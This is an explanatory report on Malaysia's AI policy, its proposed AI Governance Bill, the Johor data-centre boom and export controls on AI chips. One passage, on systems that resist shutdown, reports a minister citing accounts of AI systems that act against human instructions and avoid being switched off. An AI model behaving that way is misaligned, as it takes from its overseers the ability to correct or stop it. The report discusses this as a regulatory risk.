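# Malaysia's AI policy, the Johor data-centre boom and controls on AI chips

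## How has Malaysia governed AI since 2021?

Malaysia is a federation of thirteen states in Southeast Asia. Johor, the state at the southern tip of the Malay Peninsula, faces Singapore across a narrow strait. Since 2021 it has become one of the region's main sites for data centres, which are large buildings that house computer servers and the power and cooling equipment to run them day and night. Operators measure a data centre by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, equal to 1,000 MW). This is only a rough guide to computing power, because data centres with the same electricity supply can hold very different chips. An AI chip is a high-performance processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that companies use to train and run AI models.

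Much of the data-centre capacity in Johor runs on American chips, so US rules on who may receive them matter a great deal there. American companies are also among the biggest investors. *Advancing with AI at the fore* (Sharef, 2025) lists commitments of more than $6.5 billion from Oracle, $6.2 billion from Amazon Web Services and $2.2 billion from Microsoft, all hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres). By industry estimates, Chinese customers account for about half of Johor's capacity, and the United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China.

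Several ministries share responsibility for governing AI. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) runs export controls, and the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) approves and counts investments. AI policy began with the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) and has since moved to a separate Digital Ministry, which has existed since 2024 and is headed by Gobind Singh Deo.

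### The roadmap for 2021–2025

MOSTI wrote the country's first national AI policy, the *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025 (AI-RMAP)* (2021), with Universiti Teknologi Malaysia and PIKOM, a technology industry association. The roadmap has six strategies: governance, research, digital infrastructure, talent, public awareness and adoption ("acculturating AI"), and an "innovation ecosystem" of joint projects between government, universities, industry and society. AI governance within organisations was at an early stage. In a survey of 173, nearly half had no AI committee or task force, and 58% had done nothing about AI rules or ethics.

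The economic target came from a 2018 simulation using McKinsey data, in which AI added 1.2 percentage points to baseline growth of 4.4% a year. MOSTI called that 30% more growth (it is nearer 27%) and made it the minimum target. There were also dozens of smaller targets, each with a lead agency. Some were very large, such as cloud computing in 80% of organisations, 87,500 educators competent in AI, and 133,000 technicians and skilled workers retrained. Others were small by comparison, such as 20 postgraduate scholarships and RM25 million (less than $6 million) of ring-fenced research money. A fair number were counts of activity, such as 260 podcasts, 12 online publications and four workshops on sharing data across government, which an agency could meet without changing much.

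MOSTI concluded that agencies were planning AI work separately and that nobody coordinated them. It proposed an AI Coordination and Implementation Unit, a lean "apex" body that would settle AI questions across government, carry out the roadmap and answer directly to the science minister. The unit does not seem to have been created in that form. Sharef names a different body, a National Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Committee, which MOSTI set up to coordinate and monitor the work. The entry in the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap (AI‑Rmap)* (2026), dated four months after the roadmap ended, still describes the unit as "proposed" in one paragraph and as the monitoring mechanism in another.

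Sharef reports some of what the roadmap delivered: a technical committee on AI standards, a rise in AI funding for research universities from RM20 million in 2024 to RM50 million in 2025, and the country's first university faculty devoted to AI, which opened at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia in May 2024. None of this shows how many technicians retrained or how many small firms moved to the cloud, and the government does not appear to have published a review that does. MOSTI had proposed an annual assessment of economic impact, but results from one are also hard to find. The roadmap also came late. AI Malaysia's *About NAIO*, a page of the government's present AI agency, dates it to August 2022, when most of its first phase had passed. ChatGPT came out three months later, and MIDA's *Charting a cohesive national strategy for AI* (2024) argued that generative AI had forced an update.

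### Guidelines nobody can break

On 20 September 2024 MOSTI launched the National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics, which are based on seven principles it had already set out in the roadmap. Fairness means, for example, that people with similar symptoms or finances should get the same recommendation from a medical or lending system. Reliability, safety and control means that a system should behave consistently even in conditions its makers did not foresee. The principles of privacy and security, inclusiveness, and transparency closely resemble those in other countries' codes. Accountability means that the people who design and deploy a system are responsible for it. The last principle, the pursuit of human benefit and happiness, is more a general aim than a standard for testing a system.

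The guidelines are meant for end users, policymakers, and developers and providers of AI, according to the law firm Skrine's *National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics Launched*. The science minister described them as voluntary guidance for industry while the government worked on laws, and another law firm, Rahmat Lim & Partners (2024), also advised that they were not legally binding. Because no Act of Parliament backs the seven principles, a company that ignored them all would not be fined for doing so or face an AI regulator. Anyone harmed by its system would have to rely on older law, such as data protection, contract or negligence.

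Voluntary guidance can still be useful if it gives engineers practical instructions. *Leading Regional AI Governance* (2025), by the civil-society group Sinar Project, found Malaysia's guidance weak in this respect, with broad ethical principles but an urgent lack of "operational assurances". The government responded in July 2026 with an AI Code of Ethics, which is also voluntary. AI Malaysia describes the code as linking the seven principles to the design and deployment of actual systems.

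### The National AI Office and its successor

Malaysia set up the coordinating body that MOSTI had wanted, but placed it under the Digital Ministry instead. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim opened the National AI Office (NAIO) on 12 December 2024, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Launches National AI Office (NAIO)* (2024). MyDIGITAL Corporation, an agency under the ministry, housed it as a kind of start-up. The National AI Office's *About NAIO* lists seven deliverables for its first year: an action plan for 2026–2030, a regulatory framework, faster adoption of AI in the main sectors, a code of ethics, a study of AI's impact on government, a report on AI trends, and datasets.

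By its first anniversary the office had a draft action plan and little else that an outsider could check. Gobind first expected to table the plan in December 2025, according to The Star's *National AI Action Plan 2026-2030 to be tabled in December* (2025), and NAIO circulated a draft for comment until the end of that November. By May 2026 the launch had moved to the third quarter, according to The Star's *AI action plan poised for 3Q launch* (2026), and it took place on 28 July. The code of ethics appeared the same month. The regulatory framework became a Bill that is still not before Parliament. There is no clear public sign that NAIO finished the impact study, the trend report or the datasets. It did assemble 170 expert advisers from government, industry, universities and civil society in seven working groups, according to The Sun's *Malaysia’s AI bill to introduce statutory duty of care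 for developers* (2026).

The plan has 28 initiatives, half for sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing and half for groundwork such as talent, data and computing power. AI Malaysia's *National AI Action Plan 2026* targets 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points of extra growth a year, 300,000 to 500,000 new AI-related jobs, and a place in the world's top twenty for AI readiness by 2028 and the top ten by 2030. The upper growth figure is the same 1.2 points that MOSTI took from the McKinsey data. The simulation was eight years old by 2026, and no one had published a finding on whether the first plan affected growth. AI Malaysia does not name the readiness index. Malaysia ranked 28th on the one MOSTI used in 2021, from the consultancy Oxford Insights.

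Anwar launched AI Malaysia Berhad, a permanent company under the Digital Ministry, alongside the plan ("Berhad" is Malay for a limited company). It is NAIO in a new legal form with a broader mandate. AI Malaysia calls NAIO an "incubation office" and lists six functions for itself: strategy, delivery of the action plan, governance and assurance, international partnerships, building national capability, and an AI safety institute. A permanent company can hire specialists and outlast a minister more easily than a temporary office can. The company is not a regulator, and the government needs its Bill for that.

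### The AI Governance Bill

Gobind told the Dewan Rakyat, the lower house of Parliament, on 24 November 2025 that the Bill was "nearly complete", as reported in The Star's *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind* (2025). The following spring, his ministry's agency was still looking for consultants to help draft it. The tender in MyDIGITAL's *Request for Proposal (RFP)* closed on 14 April 2026 and covered everything from a review of existing laws to the text of the Bill. NAIO published a consultation paper on 10 July 2026 and gave the public three weeks to reply. Access Partnership's *Malaysia’s proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026) placed the Bill in a "pre-drafting phase". The measures described below are therefore proposals, and may change before the Bill reaches Parliament.

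The law would cover AI systems placed on the market, put into service, designed, developed or used in Malaysia, and systems used by a deployer established there, wherever the servers are. Baker McKenzie reads this as intentionally broad. Most public objections come from firms that advise companies. Access Partnership's first objection is that a foreign cloud service could fall under Malaysian law because one Malaysian customer uses it. The complaint is fair on cost, but Malaysians use a good deal of AI hosted abroad, which a law limited to systems hosted in Malaysia would not cover.

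The word "developed" could matter as much as the Bill's reach abroad. If a Chinese or American company rents servers in Johor and trains a model there for users in other countries, it has arguably developed an AI system in Malaysia. Access Partnership counts data centres among the businesses the Bill could cover. It is unclear how far NAIO intends this. The government has separately floated a law on monitoring data centres.

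NAIO proposes to exempt people who use AI in their private or home lives, along with any system that serves solely to defend the country or keep it secure. Because of the word "solely", the law would presumably still cover a face-recognition system that the police share with a transport operator. Gobind said at the launch that the Bill would govern AI systems and leave AI-generated content to existing laws, according to a summary in MLex's *Malaysia launches consultation on AI governance bill* (2026).

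**Developers and deployers.** A developer is anyone who materially shapes what a system can do, how well it performs or what risks it carries. This includes a company that trains a model (the makers of ILMU, a Malaysian language model, would qualify) and one that adapts it, builds it into a larger product or modifies it later. A deployer decides whether, where and how the system runs. One organisation can be both. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model and tunes it on its own patients' data would be a deployer and probably a developer as well.

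Both would owe "due regard" to five principles: human dignity, transparency and explainability, accountability, safety and security, and data governance. Due regard means applying the principles actively and in proportion to the system's likely impact. Access Partnership objects that the two sets of duties can overlap, so companies along a supply chain would have to renegotiate who is responsible for what. That seems right, and it may be partly intended, since NAIO wants a traceable chain of responsibility that ends in identifiable persons. A more basic uncertainty is how strong the duty would be. The Sun reports that Deputy Digital Minister Wilson Ugak Kumbong told Parliament the Bill would create a statutory duty of care. Lawyers usually understand that as a duty whose breach an injured person can sue over. A duty to have regard to principles is often weaker, and it is unclear which the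 drafters will write.

NAIO starts from four kinds of harm: death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a constitutional liberty, and breach of any written law. It then sorts systems into three risk tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Developed or deployed with intent to cause harm | Prohibition |
| High risk | No intent to harm, but a risk that harm occurs | Risk assessment, documentation, human oversight, monitoring, mitigation |
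| Low risk | No foreseeable material harm | Due regard to the principles, lighter compliance |

Assessors would weigh how likely, severe and widespread the harm would be, and how long it would last or whether it could be undone. Access Partnership says the paper points to clinical care, welfare decisions, employment and critical infrastructure as likely high-risk uses. It also warns that the effect on companies will depend on how the final text defines "high-risk" and "harm".

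The phrase "breach of any written law" in those definitions is too broad. Read literally, it would make a chatbot that might defame somebody or reproduce a copyrighted song high-risk, alongside a system that doses patients. The top tier is too narrow because it depends on intent, so no system would be banned merely for being too dangerous if nobody meant any harm by it. The European Union's AI Act instead prohibits a list of named practices.

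**Regulators.** A new Central AI Authority would keep the risk framework, investigate incidents, issue directions and help other public bodies build expertise. It could delegate powers to existing regulators as "sectoral leads", who would turn the national baseline into codes for their own industries. Access Partnership expects this to create inconsistent obligations, especially for companies that work in several sectors. NAIO argues that the present reliance on sector rules risks fragmentation and that a common baseline would reduce it, as Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) explain. A baseline could reduce fragmentation and still leave some inconsistencies between sectors. Bank Negara Malaysia, the central bank, has already published a discussion paper on AI in finance, the subject of Rajah & Tann Asia's *Bank Negara Malaysia Issues Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, and is unlikely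 to wait for the new authority's direction on how banks should behave.

Developers and deployers would have to report AI incidents, describing the event, the foreseeable harm, the steps they took to contain it and, where applicable, the root cause. Members of the public could complain to the authority directly. Reportable incidents would include near misses, as well as weaknesses and "unexpected effects" that could lead to harm. Unless the drafters add a threshold, this could require very frequent reports for a large language model. The authority would investigate, publish or issue findings, and build a repository of technical records. NAIO wants to connect to sectors' existing reporting channels rather than duplicate them.

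Companies would be able to test AI systems in sandboxes, which are supervised settings with relaxed rules. The authority could run one central sandbox or let sectoral leads run their own. Baker McKenzie expects small firms to benefit most.

Neither Baker McKenzie nor Rahmat Lim & Partners lists a scale of fines among the proposals, so it is hard to judge how much more this law would constrain a company inclined to ignore the 2024 guidelines.

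### Systems that resist shutdown

Gobind spoke of the Bill in more dramatic terms when he closed his ministry's budget debate on 28 October 2026. He told the Dewan Rakyat that the government recognised the risk of autonomous AI, including systems that act against human instructions and avoid being switched off, and cited reports by the American developer Anthropic. According to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*, he also promised that the Bill would focus on impersonation and on false information that is hard to trace. This seems to conflict with his July statement that the Bill would not regulate content, unless the aim is to regulate the tools that produce the fakes.

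The July proposals fit the shutdown problem only loosely. A model that evades its operators does so without the developer intending it, so it would fall in the high-risk tier, where the remedies are testing, oversight and monitoring. Those remedies are sensible if somebody in Malaysia can test for such behaviour. The Malaysia AI Safety Institute (MY-AISafe), a unit of AI Malaysia, is meant to acquire that skill. GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute* reported that it was introduced at the July launch to give regulators and organisations technical help in evaluating risks. Gobind told Parliament on 24 November that the government was still developing the institute, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). He also spoke that day about a more immediate worry, children who become emotionally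 dependent on AI companions, and said that incident reports under the Bill would help the government decide on mandatory responses.

The timetable has slipped again. In July, Access Partnership expected the Bill to reach Parliament in November or December 2026. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reported on 5 October that the minister expected to table it early in 2027. Until Parliament passes it, only the voluntary guidelines and older laws apply to AI.

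### The ASEAN chairmanship

Malaysia also tried to influence its neighbours' approach to AI. It chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2025, and Kuala Lumpur hosted a regional AI summit that August. The chairmanship's main result on AI was the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which MyDIGITAL, the Digital Ministry's agency, calls a "key legacy" of the chairmanship in *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*.

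The network is best understood as a forum for cooperation. ASEAN works by consensus and has no legislature to make law for its members, so a company in Johor would have no obligations to the network unless Malaysia's Parliament imposed them. There is little public information about what the network has done since 2025, and no binding agreement from the August summit is easy to find. MY-AISafe would be the obvious Malaysian participant once it has the staff to take part.

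## Why did data centres come to Johor, and what limits their growth?

While federal ministries were writing roadmaps and guidelines for AI, Johor went from almost no data centres to more than a gigawatt of capacity. The first cause was Singapore's pause on approving new data centres, which began in 2019 and lasted until 2022. Singapore had been building them for a decade, and the industry was straining its land, water and electricity. Companies with customers there had to build somewhere else, and Johor was the closest place with room. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) puts Johor's gain from the pause at US$35 billion, though some of that money would probably have come anyway.

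A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so for most purposes a server in southern Johor is as good as one in Singapore. Land and electricity are cheaper in Johor. Malaysia also offers tax breaks, including an allowance for companies that build digital infrastructure (since 2022) and low corporate tax for some AI-related businesses in the Johor–Singapore Special Economic Zone (since 2025). These two probably mattered less than location, because the first large projects started before either existed.

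Chinese demand for AI chips came later. The United States has barred sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still lawfully rent computing power from data centres in other countries, an arrangement known as remote access. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, describes Chinese companies turning to South-east Asia for this. It also helped that governments in the region were keen to do business with both Washington and Beijing (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*). A US rule of November 2026 now threatens these rentals.

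### Approved, built and running

Malaysia approved RM1.25 billion of data-centre investment in 2021, or 0.4% of all investment approved that year (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). In the first nine months of 2026, MIDA counted RM123.5 billion for data centres and cloud computing across 86 projects, or 35.2% of the total. These sums are what investors estimate they will spend, and much of the money may never arrive.

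Approvals seem to have slowed even before the US rule. Teoh gives RM95.8 billion for the first half of 2026, an average of about RM48 billion a quarter. That leaves less than RM28 billion for the third quarter, if Teoh's figure and the nine-month total count the same things. Very large projects come in at irregular intervals, so one weak quarter may not indicate a lasting slowdown.

Johor's running capacity has also grown, from 10 MW in 2021 to 1,110 MW of live IT load now (the power available to the servers themselves), according to figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank in Mustaffa (2026), *Johor’s data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries*. Knight Frank ranks Johor third in the Asia-Pacific region, after Tokyo and Singapore. A tracking website lists 31 operating sites in the state, and another 65 projects are at various stages of approval. JLL, another property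 consultancy, expects Johor to reach 7,000 MW if developers finish everything they are building or planning.

Nationally, the government counted 117 data centres in November 2026, of which 55 were reportedly operating. The newest projects have barely started. A federal Data Centre Task Force has vetted applications since February 2025, and two ministries have given Parliament different accounts of its approvals:

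| Ministry and date of count | Approved | Operating | Under construction | Planned | Estimated investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Ministry, July 2026 | 27 | 1 | 26 | 0 | RM226 billion |
| MITI, 1 November 2026 | 60 | 4 | 13 | 43 | RM368 billion |

The July figures come from 蕃新聞's *馬來西亞資料中心核准27案，只有1座開始營運* (2026), a Taiwanese report of the ministry's reply, and the November figures come from Astro Awani's *Projek pusat data di Semenanjung catat pelaburan diluluskan RM368.39 bilion*. The number of building sites is unlikely to have halved in three months, so the Digital Ministry probably counted as "under construction" some projects that MITI calls "planned". By MITI's stricter count, more than two-thirds of the approved projects have not started construction.

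### Who builds and who rents

Hyperscalers often build their own data centres. Google plans to spend US$15 billion on data centres and cloud operations in Malaysia over two years, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026), in addition to earlier commitments from Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft. Other sites belong to developers, who provide the building, power and cooling, and lease space to tenants who bring their own servers. Some tenants rent out their computing power, so the company that uses a chip in Johor may be two or three contracts away from the company that owns the building.

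DayOne, a Singapore-based developer and formerly the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS, is one of Johor's biggest data-centre landlords. In October 2026 seven banks agreed to lend it another RM15 billion, bringing its Johor financing to RM30 billion (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*).

The best-known Malaysian project is at Kulai, north of the state capital, Johor Bahru. In December 2023, YTL Power, part of the YTL conglomerate, announced a partnership there worth about RM20 billion with Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. YTL designed the campus for up to 500 MW, with its own solar farm, and rents out the computing power of Nvidia's chips as a cloud service. Unlike at most sites in Johor, a Malaysian company therefore earns money from the computing as well as the building.

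The Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba have invested in Johor. Malaysia's trade minister announced in June 2024 that ByteDance, which created TikTok, planned to spend about RM10 billion on an AI hub in Malaysia and a further RM1.5 billion on data-centre facilities in Johor. Nationally, approved American investment was about RM60 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and Chinese and Singaporean investment about RM38 billion each, according to MIDA. These figures don't show how much of the data-centre investment is Chinese, because they cover every industry. They also record the investor's country, so a Singaporean-owned data centre with Chinese tenants would count as Singaporean investment.

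The industry estimate that about half of capacity serves the Chinese market covers about 1.4 GW across all of Malaysia, according to Teoh. Nobody outside the industry can check it, because Malaysian rules do not require data centres to reveal their end users. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to collect some information about customers and to limit Chinese business to at most 49% of their services. That cap makes a figure near half plausible for those partners, but it is not evidence about data centres that Chinese companies run for themselves.

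The phrase "serves the Chinese market" is also vague. It could mean a laboratory in Beijing training a model remotely, or a Chinese-owned shopping app with customers in Jakarta. Mustaffa's industry sources say Malaysian data centres host social media and e-commerce as well as AI, and much of that work does not need restricted chips. The estimate is a reasonable rough measure of how much Malaysian landlords depend on Chinese tenants, but a poor measure of how many advanced chips Chinese companies use.

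### How much electricity will they need?

On 4 November 2026 Johari Ghani, the minister in charge of MITI, told reporters that the 117 data centres had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW. On paper, that is more than the 22,500 MW the energy ministry expects the whole country to need in 2027. Peak demand across Peninsular Malaysia, which includes Johor and most of the country's population, first passed 20,000 MW only in 2024.

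Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof gave Parliament much smaller numbers in October. Data centres had been approved for 12.3GW of energy capacity as of August (The Star, *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told*, 2026), and they were using just 58.5% of their contracted power (The Star, *Data centres using just 58.5% of contracted power, says Fadillah*, 2026).

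| Measure, for data centres across Malaysia | MW |
|---|---|
| Combined maximum demand of the 117, November 2026 | about 23,500 |
| Electricity supply approved, August 2026 | 12,300 |
| Projected maximum demand by 2030 | 8,390 |
| Demand under contract, August 2026 | 2,346 |
| Actual use, August 2026 | 1,374 |

Actual use was less than 6% of Johari's figure, which makes sense only if he was adding up what every project might draw once complete and full. Even the contracted figure is well above use, because operators contract for the load of a full building, while tenants move in hall by hall and servers rarely all run at full power. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that operators may also sign for large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, because the profit from later demand can exceed the penalty for not using it.

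The 2030 projection is more useful for planning, but it still implies a sixfold increase from the August figure in little more than four years. It is also hard to reconcile with the energy ministry's longer forecast, in which data centres take 11% of demand in 2027 (roughly 2,500 MW) and 21% of 49,800 MW in 2050 (roughly 10,500 MW). Both projections can be right only if the industry grows very fast until 2030 and then almost stops growing.

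Even without data centres, the ministry forecasts that Malaysia's electricity demand will rise from about 20,000 MW to 39,000 MW. Data centres account for about 30% of the total increase, so the forecast does not support the Straits Times headline that they will double the country's demand.

The grid can cope for now. Zulkifli (2026), in *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data*, reported an assurance in late November that the country would have enough power for the next two years. After that, Malaysia will have to build more generating capacity. Officials see a gap of 9 GW in gas-fired capacity to fill by 2032, and data centres used a record 9.3% of electricity in the second week of August, during a long hot spell, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026).

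A power station takes decades to pay for itself, but some data-centre operators commit for much shorter periods and could leave before then. Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia's power system* reports the worry that this could make the cost of new plants and lines hard to recover. Other customers would then presumably pay more. A new tariff schedule in July 2025 had already raised prices for the largest users, and in November 2026 the government announced a separate wholesale market for data centres and other large consumers, to protect supply for households and factories. How well it protects household bills will depend on who pays for any plants and lines that turn out not to be needed.

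The strain will be greatest in Johor. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that data centres could take about 40% of the state's electricity by 2035 (cited in Hsiao, 2026, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*). Natazha Harris, who heads the state agency Invest Johor, told Mustaffa that the electricity and water utilities had brought forward upgrades planned for 2030 or 2035.

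Coal and gas generate most of the peninsula's power, so more data centres mean more emissions unless cleaner supply grows as fast. This is the main complaint of RimbaWatch, an environmental group that mapped 66 sites for Aliran's *Data centres are driving up Malaysia's emissions* (2026). The government is considering replacing some coal with nuclear power, though this would not happen before 2040. Some operators buy solar power, and Bridge Data Centres says it meets more than half of its needs in Johor that way. But data centres run all night, so without a great deal of storage the rest of their power has to come from the grid.

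### Water and permission to build

Data centres also use water for cooling. Malaysia's central bank estimates that a 50 MW site can use as much water as 2,200 households and as much electricity as 22,000. If that ratio held across Johor's 1,110 MW, the state's data centres would use as much water as about 49,000 households and as much electricity as nearly half a million. Power looks like the tighter limit overall, but water is harder to bring in from elsewhere, and a single site that uses a lot of it can strain a district's supply.

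How much water a data centre uses depends heavily on its design. Evaporating water is a cheap way to remove heat, while a closed circuit reuses the same water. The Japanese company NTT says it will use a closed circuit in Johor, and China's ZDATA says its site there runs entirely on treated wastewater.

Johor began vetting data-centre applications more strictly in 2024, and officials said late that year that a state committee had rejected nearly 30% of applications. In late 2025 the state banned two categories of very water-intensive data centre, which can need up to 50 million litres a day. New projects must also show where their electricity will come from, and approval increasingly depends on a renewable supply. This vetting affects which projects go ahead more than how many, and Johor's planned capacity is still several times what it runs today.

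State governments are tempted to approve too many data centres, since they gain the investment while the federal government has to worry about the national grid. Johari told Parliament in October 2026 that states sometimes approved projects without considering the available water (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*). By late November the official position was firmer. Companies will not get permission for new data centres unless they can secure enough water without harming household supply (Saidina, 2026, *Pembangunan pusat data harus berupaya pastikan bekalan air cukup*).

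Projects also need approval from the federal task force, which received more than 40 applications in the first eight or nine months of 2026, according to The Star's *Data centre task force receives over 40 applications in 2026* (2026). Approved projects must have at least 30% local content and report to MIDA every six months. In November, Anwar responded to public concern by pointing to environmental conditions that he called strict, according to The Star's *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Anwar* (2026). Because so many projects are unbuilt, the government has had little chance to show whether it will enforce these conditions.

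### Pylons, dust and noise

Malaysia's first protests against a data centre took place in southern Johor in February 2026. Residents of two townships in Iskandar Puteri, a planned city west of Johor Bahru, objected to construction dust and other nuisances from a nearby development. Other neighbourhoods have complained about noise and the transmission towers that bring in power.

Mustaffa interviewed Lee Shi Qing, a finance manager who had bought a terraced house in the area for about RM1 million. Construction then began on a 64 MW data centre nearby, and new pylons went up. She put the house up for sale, partly because she did not want to live near high-voltage lines, and received two enquiries in six months. Scientific evidence does not establish a health risk at the distances involved, but a local property consultant told Mustaffa that homes facing pylons can lose a significant share of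 potential buyers regardless of this evidence.

It is hard to know how much of this the data centres have caused. Johor had more than 4,000 completed homes and nearly 10,000 serviced apartments unsold in the first half of 2026, the most in Malaysia, and Lee herself blamed the glut. The Straits Times found more than 200 transmission towers around Iskandar Puteri, about a fifth of which appeared to have been built since late 2025, but could not tell which ones served data centres. Complaints can still slow construction. According to JLL, 57% of data-centre projects worldwide were delayed by at least three months in 2025, and the causes included residents' objections, grid connections and equipment.

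### Jobs and local suppliers

The government justifies the data centres mainly by the quality of the jobs they would bring. The Digital Ministry expects the first 27 task-force projects to create 4,053 jobs, of which 3,523 are highly skilled, in fields such as electrical engineering, networks and cybersecurity. Gobind expects Malaysians to fill nearly 90% of the skilled posts, according to The Star's *Over 4,000 jobs expected from 27 approved data centre projects* (2026). Such a job could be valuable to an engineer in Johor who might otherwise commute to Singapore.

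However, these jobs are very few relative to the investment. RM226 billion divided by 4,053 jobs is about RM56 million per job. Ramanan, another federal minister, acknowledged in Malaysiakini's *Number of data centre jobs not proportional to announced investment value* (2026) that employment does not rise in proportion to investment, and gave the same answer about skills. Much of the spending on an AI data centre goes on imported chips, which need few people to maintain.

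By MITI's rule of thumb, building a 200 MW data centre employs 1,600 to 2,400 people at a time for 18 to 36 months, and running it takes 200 to 400 permanent staff, or one or two per megawatt. At that rate, Johor's live capacity supports roughly 1,100 to 2,200 permanent jobs on site. MITI also told Parliament that the industry had created 8,435 jobs by November 2026. With only four of the 60 task-force projects in operation, many of those are likely to be temporary construction jobs.

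Suppliers could gain more than employees do. Ng Sze Han, who handles investment for the state government of Selangor, told Reuters that data centres had "delivered limited spillover to the local economy" in the past. In response, Selangor has its own requirement of 30% local content, in areas such as chip design and cooling systems. In April, the opposition Socialist Party criticised a RM1.75 billion project in the state for putting corporations ahead of communities.

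The effect of a 30% rule depends on what counts as local. If the government measures it by value, the rule would direct nearly RM68 billion of the first 27 projects' spending to Malaysian suppliers. But land, concrete and building labour might fill a good part of the quota, and most of those would have been local anyway. A Malaysian company that learned to make cooling equipment for Johor, by contrast, could later sell it abroad. The six-monthly reports to MIDA should show which kind of local spending the rule is producing, and publishing them would support the government's case better than announcing another investment total.

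## How do Malaysia and the United States control AI chips in Malaysia?

The US government has two worries about AI chips in Malaysia. The first is diversion, in which a company brings Nvidia servers into Malaysia and then ships them to China without the required US licence. The second is remote access, in which Chinese companies rent servers that stay in Johor. Such rentals were generally lawful until November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues US export controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

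Evidence of both chips passing through Malaysia and remote access to chips there came out in 2025. That February, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use servers that probably contained Nvidia chips, in transactions worth about US$390 million. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and Singapore's law minister said investigators did not know whether they had stayed there, so the chips may have been sent on to another country. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train an AI model on about 300 rented Nvidia servers. This is an example of remote access, for which the company would not have needed to smuggle anything.

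In early July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule restricting AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia announced its own control ten days later.

### The permit rule of July 2025

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 (STA) requires permits for the export of listed goods such as military equipment and nuclear materials. Section 12 extends the law to unlisted goods that might help somebody build weapons of mass destruction. On 14 July 2025 MITI used that section to issue Directive No. 1/2025, which covers the export, transhipment and transit of advanced AI chips and took effect the same day.

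An exporter first checks the product against technical limits in an annex. The main category copies the American one, according to Baker McKenzie. It relies largely on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The annex excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, has a TPP of about 5,000, and its successor, the H100, about 15,800. Other categories cover computers and security equipment that contain such chips.

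The exporter must notify MITI only if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips may serve a "restricted activity". This means supporting the development, production, use or spread of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or dealing with people who do so.

If that test is met, the exporter emails an AI Chip Assessment form to MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the chips move. The secretariat replies by email to say whether the shipment needs a permit, as Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) explains. A permit application must include the manufacturer's classification of the product and a re-export licence from the country the chips came from. Malaysia would therefore not normally grant a permit for an Nvidia chip until the United States had agreed to the shipment.

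A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million. An individual faces a fine of up to RM10 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. The maximums are half as large for those who break the rule unknowingly, presumably to cover exporters who overlooked good reasons to be suspicious.

### What the directive leaves out

MITI announced a much broader rule than it enacted. Its press statement, carried in Bernama's *MITI Imposes Permit Requirement On US-Origin AI Chip Exports, Transshipments*, said that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a permit. The directive does not mention where a chip comes from, and it applies only where there is knowledge or suspicion of a link to weapons. Suppose a trader in Johor wants to send 500 H100s to an online retailer in Shanghai and has no reason to suspect such a link. The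 trader would need a Malaysian permit according to the press statement, but would not have to notify MITI under the directive. Sending the chips without an American licence would still break US law, but enforcing that law is up to the United States.

A law about weapons of mass destruction is hard to apply to a dispute about computing power. The United States restricts AI chips to China partly because of weapons, but also to keep Chinese companies from training the most capable models. Most of the likely buyers are technology companies with no known part in a weapons programme. Both law firms said in 2025 that it was unclear how MITI would treat exports with no weapons link.

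MITI described the directive as a way to close gaps while it considered adding US-origin AI chips to the strategic items list. Listing them would solve most of the problem, because exporters of listed goods need a permit regardless of what they know about the buyer. The law firm DNH mentions amendments to the STA proposed in 2026. There is no clear public record of MITI listing the chips since then, or of any permit or prosecution under the directive.

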